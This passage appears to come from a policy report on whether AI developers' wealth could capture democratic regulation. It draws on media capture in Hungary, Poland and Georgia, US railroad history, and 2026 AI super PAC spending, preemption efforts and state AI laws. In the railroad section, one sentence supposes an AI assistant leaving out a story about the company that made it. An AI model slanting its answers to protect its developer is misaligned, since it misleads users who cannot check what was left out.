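A merger of that size would normally need approval from the competition authority, which KESMA notified on 28 November. On 5 December the government decreed that the merger was "of national strategic importance", which put it outside competition law. The Hungarian Competition Authority (2018) announced the next day that it would not investigate. The decree came two days before the authority had to decide whether to open an inquiry, according to Index's *Orbán exempts new propaganda conglomerate from competition law* (2018). A Budapest court later confirmed that the authority had no power to examine the merger, as the Hungarian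 Competition Authority (2020) reported.

The government defended the decision by saying it wanted to save the printed press and had used the same power before. According to the Government Communication Centre (2018), this was the twenty-first such decision.

Companies without friends in government fared worse. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) describes steep taxes on foreign-owned supermarkets and mining royalties of up to 90% of turnover on makers of building materials. It also cites complaints from campaign groups that the competition authority chose its targets politically. The authority had opened cartel investigations into companies owned by a critic of the governing party and by a businessman who had divorced the daughter of a tycoon close to Orbán. Such a government might exempt an AI developer it favoured from testing while sending inspectors to the developer's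 rivals. The number of AI laws or fines would then be a poor measure of whether the industry was under control.

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 53% of the party-list vote to Fidesz's 39%, on a record turnout of about 79%. Orbán conceded the same night.

Voters did this even though public television strongly favored the government. Hispán's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), written on behalf of Council of Europe observers, reported that the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of news airtime on the main public channel, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza received about 29%, mostly negative. Hispán describes several things that outweighed this, including high inflation, worsening public services, a scandal over a presidential pardon, and an opposition that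 had united behind one party. Magyar campaigned in person in more than 700 towns and villages, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), which let many voters judge him without relying on state television.

The electoral system that Fidesz had shaped also helped its opponent, Tisza. The system gives extra seats to the largest party, and these seats had repeatedly helped Fidesz win two-thirds majorities. In 2026 they helped Tisza turn 53% of the vote into 141 of 199 seats, eight more than the 133 needed to change the constitution. With ten fewer seats, Magyar would still have become prime minister but would have needed votes from other parties to undo Orbán's most protected laws.

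KESMA and other pro-Fidesz outlets depended heavily on the state. The European Commission cites estimates that state advertising supplied up to 75–80% of KESMA's revenue. That money dried up after the election, and scores of outlets and influencers tied to Fidesz cut back or closed, according to ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026). Political Wire's *Orban’s Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the pro-Orbán publisher Mediaworks was dismissing hundreds of journalists by June.

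Mediaset, which earned its money from private advertisers, survived every change of government in Italy. KESMA lost its income when the politicians who protected it were voted out. An AI developer with millions of paying customers would be more like Mediaset, because voting out its protectors would not take away its income.

Opposition parties now nominate half of the media council under the new government, whereas Fidesz had nominated every member of the old one, according to ABC News. But Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) points out that the reform of public broadcasting centralises control, even though it also writes independence into law. In July 2026, three months after the election, the European Commission found that parliament had not yet acted to make state advertising fair, and that the government could still exempt mergers from review by calling them strategic, the power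 that had protected KESMA.

### Poland

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won a majority in Poland's parliament in October 2015, but not enough seats to change the constitution. It first moved against the Constitutional Tribunal, which could have struck down its laws. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the tribunal, and PiS filled their seats with its own choices. PiS also took over public television within weeks.

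PiS helped favoured companies in the media market mainly through Orlen, an oil refiner that the state already controlled. In 2021 Orlen bought Polska Press, which published 20 of Poland's 24 regional daily newspapers. The competition authority approved the purchase. A court suspended that approval while it heard an appeal, but Orlen replaced many of the editors anyway. The court eventually rejected the appeal.

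Poland's governing party, PiS, gained only partial control of the media. In 2021 it pushed a bill through parliament that would have forced the American company Discovery to sell a controlling stake in TVN, the largest private broadcaster critical of the government. The United States objected and President Andrzej Duda vetoed the bill, so the millions of Poles who watched TVN kept a major source of independent news.

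Polish voters removed PiS from government in October 2023, on a turnout of about 74%. PiS won more votes than any other party, but three opposition groups together took 248 of the 460 seats. That was enough to govern but well short of the three-fifths majority needed to overturn vetoes by President Duda, a PiS ally who was still in office.

The new government therefore looked for ways to act without passing laws. In December 2023 its culture minister used the state's rights as a shareholder to dismiss the heads of public television, and the public news channel went off the air. Duda then vetoed a bill that included money for public media. To keep control of the broadcaster, the minister put it into liquidation, a procedure meant for closing companies. Some lawyers who had spent years opposing PiS doubted that this was legal. In 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidency with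 50.9% of the vote, so the government could expect vetoes for the rest of its term.

In July 2026 the European Commission was still criticising Poland over its media, according to Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament. Press' *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie* found that restoring independent media was going almost as slowly in Budapest as in Warsaw.

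Poland's democracy suffered less damage than Hungary's but has been harder to repair in some ways. In Hungary, Fidesz had given a two-thirds majority in parliament so much power that any party that won one could change almost everything. In Poland, allies of the party that lost power kept enough offices to block most changes. A country trying to restore its AI rules after a partial capture might have the same trouble, because a president or court could block rules that a majority in parliament wanted.

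### Georgia

Bidzina Ivanishvili made a fortune in banking and metals in Russia in the 1990s. By 2012 he was worth about $6 billion, more than a third of Georgia's annual economic output. That year he founded a party, Georgian Dream, which defeated an increasingly heavy-handed government at the polls. It was Georgia's first peaceful transfer of power through an election.

In Georgia, the office of prime minister weakened first. Bidzina Ivanishvili held it for about a year, then left and continued to influence who ran the government, so the most powerful person in the country had no office from which voters or parliament could remove him. The courts weakened next, when parliament appointed Supreme Court judges for life in 2019 after a selection process that European observers criticised. The same year, after a long legal dispute, the main television channel critical of the government passed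 to a former owner who was friendlier to the government.

Georgian Dream also changed the law in ways that suited the very rich. In 2024 parliament waived several taxes for people who moved assets to Georgia from offshore tax havens. The government said the law would attract investment. Critics said it was meant to help Ivanishvili bring his wealth home before other countries could freeze it. The president vetoed the law, but parliament overrode the veto.

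Georgia's voters may no longer be able to reverse any of this. Georgian Dream, the ruling party, officially won about 54% of the vote in October 2024. International observers reported pressure on voters and widespread failures to protect ballot secrecy, and the European Parliament rejected the result. When the government suspended talks on joining the EU, large protests followed, and the police arrested hundreds of people. By the end of 2025, the courts had jailed several opposition leaders, and Georgian Dream had asked the Constitutional Court to ban the main opposition parties.

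Ivanishvili was wealthy before he gained political control, and his wealth did not come from weak Georgian regulation, so Georgia is not an example of the whole loop. It does show how much political influence private money can buy in a small country. Several AI developers are worth more than most countries produce in a year, so one that tried to influence a small state's politics could have a larger financial advantage than Ivanishvili had. But Ivanishvili also had a party and popular support in 2012, which a foreign company would find much harder to buy.

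### Weakening democracy by legal means

Most of the steps in these four countries were legal, or at least looked legal. Scholars call this autocratic legalism, the use of laws and courts by an elected government to free itself from limits on its power. In 2015 the political scientist Javier Corrales described it in Venezuela as a mixture of the use, abuse and non-use of the law. All three occurred in Hungary. The government exempted KESMA by decree, kept a state of emergency going for years and issued decrees that had little to do with the emergency. According to its critics, the competition authority did not act against the government's friends.

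The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele added that such governments often borrow individual rules from respected democracies. Many countries, for example, let ministers approve a merger in the public interest. The damage comes from how the rules combine. This power is fairly harmless if independent newspapers can report on its use and a court can overturn the minister's decision, but Hungary's government had weakened both the press and the courts.

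Suppose the government in Halden's country passes a law that lets ministers exempt "strategic" technology projects from safety rules. Ministers use it 20 times, for battery factories and telephone networks, and nobody objects. They then use it to exempt Halden's next model. A lawyer comparing the law with other countries' laws would find nothing unusual, and the government could point out, as Hungary's did, that it had made such decisions many times before. To see the problem, someone would have to look at who received the exemptions and whether anyone could still challenge them.

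The idea's weakness is that people can apply it to almost any law they dislike. Hungary's new government has used its own two-thirds majority to amend the constitution several times. It removed the president before the end of his term and limited members of parliament to 12 years in office. It also limited prime ministers to eight years, which stops Orbán from returning to the post. The eight-year limit is hard to call entrenchment because it will eventually apply to Magyar too. The 12-year limit is more doubtful because it counts past terms, and Tisza had never sat in parliament before, so it mostly affects Tisza's opponents. Global Rift suggests judging the reforms by whether courts can rule against Tisza and whether Fidesz can compete fairly in 2030.

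### Why voters put up with violations

Governments that weaken democracy often win re-election, as Fidesz did three times. One explanation is that voters don't know what is happening. Another is that they object but care more about something else.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested the second explanation. They showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of imaginary candidates, with details such as their party and their policies on tax and immigration. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings or prosecuting journalists who criticised them. The researchers measured how many votes a candidate lost by taking one of these positions.

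The average loss was 11.7%. But many of the pairs were unrealistic, with both candidates from the same party or a Democrat with Republican policies. When Graham and Svolik looked only at pairs that resembled real elections, the loss fell to 3.5%. A candidate who would otherwise have won 55% of the vote could therefore prosecute journalists and still win.

People were less willing to punish an undemocratic candidate if they strongly supported a party or if the two candidates' policies were far apart. Voting against one from their own side would have meant accepting policies they strongly opposed.

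This may help explain why Orbán finally lost. Earlier opponents had included left-wing and liberal parties that many of his supporters would never have voted for. Magyar was a conservative who had spent years in Fidesz circles, so these voters could remove Orbán without giving up most of what they believed in. This explanation fits the experiment, but inflation and the pardon scandal would also have lost Orbán votes, and nobody can tell from a single election how much each contributed.

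The experiment was also limited because its candidates were imaginary and each violation was one line in a short description. A real violation might fill the news for weeks, or voters might never hear about it.

Voters would rarely care as much about regulating AI as about tax or immigration. If only a few percent will change their vote over an attack on the courts, even fewer are likely to do so because a government exempted one company from testing. So a government that feared losing office would have little reason to worry about the exemption, even if most voters disliked it.

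### Whether recoveries last

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how often democracies recover. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) looked at every period since 1900 in which a country became substantially less democratic. It found that 52% of these declines soon turned into recoveries, which it calls U-turns. Over the last 30 years the share was 73%. In 90% of the U-turns, the country became at least as democratic as it had been before the decline.

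*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined democratic recoveries since the mid-1990s and found that in about nine out of ten, the country was becoming less democratic again within roughly five years.

Both findings can be true because the studies define recovery differently. A country might score 0.70 on a scale of democracy from 0 to 1, fall to 0.50, climb back to 0.72, and drop to 0.58 four years later. Nord and colleagues would count this as a U-turn that fully restored democracy, because they compare the score at the end of the climb with the score before the fall. Bianchi and colleagues would count it as a failed recovery, because they look at the years after the climb.

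The studies also cover different countries. Nord and colleagues include dictatorships that became harsher and then eased off, which is a kind of recovery but doesn't restore voters' control of the government. Bianchi and colleagues focus more on whether a country stays democratic. Both studies rely on experts' scores, which some scholars distrust.

Neither count includes small declines. Nord and colleagues include a decline only if a country's score fell by at least 0.1. A country could lose effective control over one industry, as Italy did over television, without its overall score falling that far.

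For AI regulation, the length of a recovery matters as much as whether it happens. The EU's AI Act took about three years to go from proposal to adoption, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until two years after that. A democracy that recovered for five years would have just enough time to pass a similar law and begin enforcing it before the next decline. It might do better to start with rules that take effect quickly and that a later government would find awkward to repeal, such as a requirement to publish safety test results.

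### Railroads and Standard Oil

The United States in the late nineteenth century is a more hopeful precedent, because wealthy companies dominated some legislatures for decades and regulation still came. Railroads gave free travel to legislators, judges and newspaper editors. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and by 1880 it controlled about 90% of American oil refining, partly because railroads secretly charged it less than its competitors. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd suggested in 1881 that the company could do almost anything it wanted with the Pennsylvania legislature.

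Farmers in the Midwest pushed several states to regulate railroad rates in the early 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1877. But in 1886 it ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, which included most long-distance freight. Congress responded the next year by creating the first federal regulator of its kind, the Interstate Commerce Commission.

The new commission was weak. Over the next two decades the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in 15 of 16 rate cases. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became the US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition. He explained that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Congress did not give the commission the power to set maximum rates until 1906. Standard Oil survived for more than 20 years after Congress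 banned monopolies, until the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies in 1911.

Regulation was therefore slow and distorted, but it was never disabled. Some historians think even that assessment is too favorable. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad companies wanted federal rules because these would limit competition and replace harsher state laws. Other historians reply that shippers fought for the rules and that railroads resisted the ones that cost them most. AI developers could similarly want a weak national law if it would protect them from stricter local ones.

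Other businesses provided much of the pressure. Merchants and independent oil producers had money to spend on lobbying, and they had a reason to spend it because they paid the high rates or lost sales to Standard Oil. AI has some opponents of this kind, such as publishers and film studios whose work developers have used without permission. But far more businesses buy AI than compete with it, and those customers might see safety rules mainly as a cost.

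The press helped too. Between 1902 and 1904 *McClure's*, a cheap magazine with a national readership, published Ida Tarbell's investigation of how Standard Oil had built its monopoly. Standard Oil had no control over how the magazine reached its readers. A journalist investigating Google today would probably depend on Google's search engine to reach some of their readers.

People could also see how the railroads were treating them. A farmer knew what it cost to send wheat to Chicago and could compare that with the price of a longer journey on a more competitive route. Someone whose AI assistant leaves out a story about the company that made it has nothing to compare its answer with, unless a researcher or a rival company tests the assistant.

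The greatest difference between railroads and AI, as with tobacco, is how fast the technology changes. Railroads ran much the same way in 1906, when Congress brought them under control, as they had in 1887, so the late rules still fit the problem. AI rules that took as long would apply to products that did not exist when the campaign for the rules began.

### The limits of historical comparison

Four countries are too few to show which kinds of democracy are most at risk. Researchers know these cases well because something went wrong in them, and have written less about countries where a wealthy media owner entered politics and democratic institutions survived. For example, the Czech billionaire Andrej Babiš owned two national newspapers when he became prime minister in 2017. He lost the 2021 election, left office peacefully and won again in 2025. A fair estimate of the danger would need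 to include every media owner who tried to enter politics, even those who failed so early that few people remember them.

Three of the four countries also had outside help. Italy, Hungary and Poland belong to the EU. Its courts ruled against some of their laws, and it withheld billions of euros from Hungary and Poland over concerns about the rule of law. Georgia, where voters have fared worst, is not a member. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, are not subject to any comparable body.

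AI was not the main cause of the decline in any of these cases. Fidesz and its allies used AI-made videos to attack opponents in 2026, and D-Hub, which supports pro-democracy campaigners, calls their use of AI a flop. But Fidesz had already dominated Hungarian media for years without AI, and it faced an angry electorate, so its defeat is weak evidence of how much the same tools could help a popular government.

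## Surveys, campaign money and votes in the contest over AI rules

Since 2023, AI companies and their investors have openly fought over the rules for their own industry, so this period is the most direct test of whether AI wealth can block AI regulation. Industry pressure has probably helped to delay and weaken some rules, but California, New York and the EU have still adopted rules. In the American elections of November 2026, the largest group campaigning for light regulation lost all three of the close general-election races it entered.

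### What voters want

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and the two parties' supporters differ less on this than on most issues. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58% of Americans worried more about too little government regulation of AI, and 21% about too much. According to Particle News, nearly two thirds of the 2,035 adults in a Politico poll published in May 2026 wanted Congress to oversee AI strictly.

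If AI companies have been using their products or platforms to turn the public against regulation, it hasn't worked so far. But these surveys asked about rules in general, and someone who supports "rules for AI safety" may have no view on whether a company should let outsiders test its models.

It is also unclear how much voters care. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could name several factors, and more of them named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI news site Transformer, concluded that AI had decided few votes outside certain local contests (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

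Those local contests were mostly about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building one in their area, mainly because of its effects on the environment and their quality of life, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). In November 2026, voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

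These votes show that ordinary citizens can still impose large costs on the AI industry, at least where the law lets them vote directly. They don't show that citizens could get a rule on model testing in the same way. A data centre is as visible to its neighbours as railroad rates were to farmers, and people can oppose one because of the noise without caring what the computers inside do.

### Who paid for the campaigns

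Much of the AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI developers or their leaders helped fund both main networks.

Leading the Future, a political funding network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), nearly all of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March 2026 came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

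Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules and also has a committee for each party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's affiliated non-profit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic specified that its money not be spent on elections. However, a gift that pays for a non-profit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

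Meta set up its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on these races. Spending totals for congressional races leave this money out, but states have passed most of the American laws that bind AI developers.

### What the totals count

Most of the $250 million in campaign money often cited in headlines about the midterms came from cryptocurrency groups. The independent researcher Molly White attributed $170.5 million to those groups and $79 million to AI groups (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Even the $79 million combines money from groups that wanted lighter AI rules with money from groups that wanted stricter ones.

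| Spending on congressional races | Amount |
|---|---|
| Crypto and AI groups together | $250 million |
| AI groups on all sides | $79 million |
| Leading the Future's network | about $38.5 million |
| Public First's two main committees | $26.8 million |

The figure for Leading the Future is the sum of its committees' spending. Think Big and American Mission spent $36.0 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which uses election filings up to 11 November. A third committee, Building the Future, spent another $2.5 million on a single Senate candidate, according to Transformer. Gage puts the same side's spending at $27.9 million, which matches what Think Big and American Mission spent in support of candidates. Gage's figure seems to leave out the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against one candidate in New York.

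The network that wants light AI regulation therefore accounted for about 15% of the $250 million. By Gage's count, groups that wanted stricter rules, including some with no connection to Public First, had spent $44.4 million, more than Leading the Future had.

Fundraising totals can mislead too. News reports credited Leading the Future with about $100 million when it launched, but Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Much of the rest was presumably pledges. The parent committee reported no direct spending on candidates because it passed its money to its affiliated committees, so adding its payments to theirs counts the same dollars twice.

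Campaign Legal Center, which advocates limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors. Its total is larger because it covers donations instead of spending and includes Anthropic's donations and money given to non-profits.

The filings are also incomplete. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group says this breaks the disclosure rules.

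### The Bores and Graham races

The most expensive contest over AI was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law as a state assembly member. Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's committees spent $15.0 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) puts the supporting total at $19 million because it also counts other groups that favour AI safety rules.

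Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote without large-scale help from any AI company. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. Leading the Future had opposed one supporter of AI rules, and may have helped defeat him, but another supporter won. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

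After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Sledge and several campaign finance experts think the groups held back because AI had become so unpopular. Another possible reason is that primaries are often a better investment. In a district as Democratic as New York's 12th, the winner of the primary is effectively elected to Congress, and far fewer people vote in the primary than in the general election.

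The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Republicans had dominated for decades. Leading the Future probably spent $4.8 million there, the total of the $2.3 million that American Mission reported and the $2.5 million that Building the Future reported, although published figures go as low as $3.2 million. Their candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

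Leading the Future also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. It finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Why win rates mislead

Political committees like to publish their win rates. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

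A group could do about as well without influencing anybody. If it backed the favourite in 74 safe races and picked a side at random in 18 close ones, it would expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90%. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side, because Fairshake put most of its money into a few close races.

The national result also distorts win rates. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026, which made groups that supported them look effective and groups that supported Republicans look wasteful. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that only 3% of the general-election money spent by SLF PAC, a large Republican group, went to the winning side, compared with 100% for WinSenate, a Democratic group. These shares are not a reliable measure of how well each group's advertisements worked.

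The same problem affects the results of groups that want stricter AI rules. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, but its Democrats generally won and its Republicans mostly lost, so the record mainly reflects how many candidates it chose from each party. Another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed six candidates, all Republicans, and all six lost.

Leading the Future's defeats are equally weak evidence that its money had no effect, since Graham might have lost by more without it. To estimate the effect of AI money, researchers would need to compare similar candidates who did and didn't receive it, much as DellaVigna and Kaplan compared similar towns with and without Fox News. That is difficult because committees usually choose to spend on candidates who are likely to win anyway.

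### How money can work without changing a result

A lawmaker who fears an expensive campaign may drop a bill, and then no campaign takes place. Suppose Halden can pay for ten campaigns against members of parliament, and each would raise the targeted member's chance of losing their seat by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that supporting the testing bill would otherwise raise a member's chance of re-election by 1 percentage point.

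If 50 members support the bill, each has a one-in-five chance of becoming a target, so a supporter loses 4 points on average and gains only 1. If 400 support it, the average loss falls to half a point. The bill is therefore safe to support only if at least 200 members do so. If members expect fewer supporters, none of them will back it, and Halden spends nothing. As in Acemoglu's model of protest, the outcome can depend on what people expect others to do.

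The threat also depends on whether lawmakers think the campaigns work. If a campaign raised the chance of defeat by only 5 percentage points, the bill would need 50 supporters to be safe instead of 200.

This is why Ohio's Senate races matter to the AI industry, even though the money came from crypto. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, lost in 2024. A crypto executive said at the time that opposing the industry was a good way to end a career. In 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of these groups' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now have less to fear.

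The advertisements don't have to mention AI to have this effect. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's political movement, while an advertisement in Texas called a Republican candidate supported by its sister committee, American Mission, a "MAGA warrior". Other politicians knew exactly why the money was being spent. Voters would have had trouble guessing that it came from people with an interest in AI rules, and only 9% of respondents in the Politico poll had heard of Leading the Future.

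Innovation Council Action, which White House adviser David Sacks supports, plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). The Nation reports that the group has pledged to spend $100 million.

Nobody has measured how many lawmakers have avoided AI bills for this reason, and bills that are never introduced leave no record. Some prominent lawmakers clearly haven't avoided them. Lasher adopted Bores's agenda right after seeing what Bores had faced, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, won a seat in Congress in November. But both represent strongly Democratic cities where AI rules are popular. A junior legislator in a marginal seat might behave differently.

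The industry could also afford to spend much more. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center, and $75.5 million is less than 0.01% of either company's value. More money might not have helped, though. A group called Texas PAC spent $181.9 million on one race in 2026, more than twice what all the AI groups spent on all their races, and its side lost.

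### Attempts to override the states

The industry's main legislative aim in the United States has been preemption, a federal rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Its supporters say companies can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Preemption doesn't necessarily weaken regulation, because Congress could replace state rules with stricter national ones. The dispute has been about proposals that would remove state rules and replace them with little.

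In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and child safety groups objected. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

Leading the Future launched the following month. This timing fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that an elite spends more on informal influence when it loses through formal institutions, but the founders may already have been planning the network.

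Supporters of preemption then tried other routes. Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can discourage a state from passing one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules, and Leading the Future was still campaigning for one at the midterms.

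These failures are strong evidence that wealthy AI companies can't simply get what they want from Congress, even with the president's support. They are weaker evidence about the future, because supporters of preemption can keep trying and need to succeed only once. States would then have to persuade both chambers and a president to reverse it.

### California and New York

Two states passed laws on the most advanced AI models during this fight, and both laws were weaker than originally proposed.

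In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers that failed to do so if serious harm resulted. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

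A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which focuses on transparency. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported this bill.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December, just after Trump's order against state AI laws. The changes removed the ban, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the law closer to California's. The law still requires developers to report serious incidents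 within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee developers.

California's rules arrived a year late and in a weaker form, which seems to fit the definitions of both slowed and distorted regulation. But legislators everywhere amend bills to get a governor's signature, and polls showing that people want AI rules don't show whether they want fines of $1 million or $30 million. The laws are clearer evidence against disablement, because two large states, one of them home to most of the leading developers, imposed duties on the industry while it lobbied against them and the president threatened to sue.

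Each law also makes the next one easier to pass. Once companies have to publish safety plans and report incidents, legislators can use that information to argue for stricter rules. This feedback loop runs in the opposite direction, toward more regulation, and a federal ban on state laws would break it.

### Delays in the European Union

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems were due to start applying in August 2026. These systems help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, education and policing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU has since postponed the requirements for these uses until December 2027.

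Industry lobbying was one reason for the delay. Dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in 2025, and the Trump administration had criticised the EU's technology rules. But the technical standards for complying with the rules were also late, and some governments worried that Europe was falling behind. Officials could have supported a delay for these reasons without being influenced by lobbyists.

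The law's chatbot disclosure rule and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026. The rules delayed longest mainly affect companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes, such as choosing job applicants, while those aimed at the developers of the most powerful models stayed closer to schedule. If the largest developers had controlled the outcome, one would expect the rules aimed at them to have been delayed longest.

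The delay could still contribute to the loop. If an automated welfare or policing system is exempt from the high-risk rules until the end of 2027, there are another 16 months in which it could damage the institutions that use it.

### Whether the industry captured the rules

Weak or late rules are often blamed on regulatory capture, but they can have other causes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions alone don't show that capture has happened in a particular case.

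For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and seven over the media. This suggests that campaign donations, the easiest kind of influence to count, may not be the most important. For example, a company that persuades officials to worry mainly about competition with China may never need to oppose a particular safety bill.

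Interviews can show which channels experts consider important, but not how often companies succeed in using them. People who study industry influence may also be more likely than others to see it. The experts worried about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals over others. Almost any real law fits one of these descriptions, so a critic could call nearly every result regulatory capture.

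A stricter test would compare each change in a bill with the requests of companies and of everyone else. Suppose Halden requests ten changes to the testing bill and gets six. If hospitals and universities had independently asked for five of those six, only the sixth is much evidence that Halden has special influence. The test would also count the four requests that parliament refused, which studies that collect only examples of successful lobbying leave out.

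By this test, the failure of preemption in 2025 counts as a large refusal. The weakening of New York's law looks more like industry influence, because companies had objected to the heavier penalties and few others had a reason to. California's SB 53 is harder to classify. Supporters of Leading the Future argue that regulation protects established companies from new competitors, and one such company, Anthropic, supported the law. But most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would do little to keep out start-ups.

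Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future paid for opposing campaigns, unlike the united elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. This made it harder for either side to dominate, but it also left the campaign for stricter rules partly dependent on a company those rules would govern. If Anthropic changed its mind, or wanted rules that suited its own products, the public would have a weaker counterweight to Leading the Future than one would expect from the spending totals.

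### The government's power to stop a release

While Congress failed to agree on a law, the Trump administration took control of some model releases without one. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell or send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice, whatever the order calls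 it. After seeing the government take a rival's models off the market, a company will think carefully before declining a voluntary test.

The public knows little about how this system works. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

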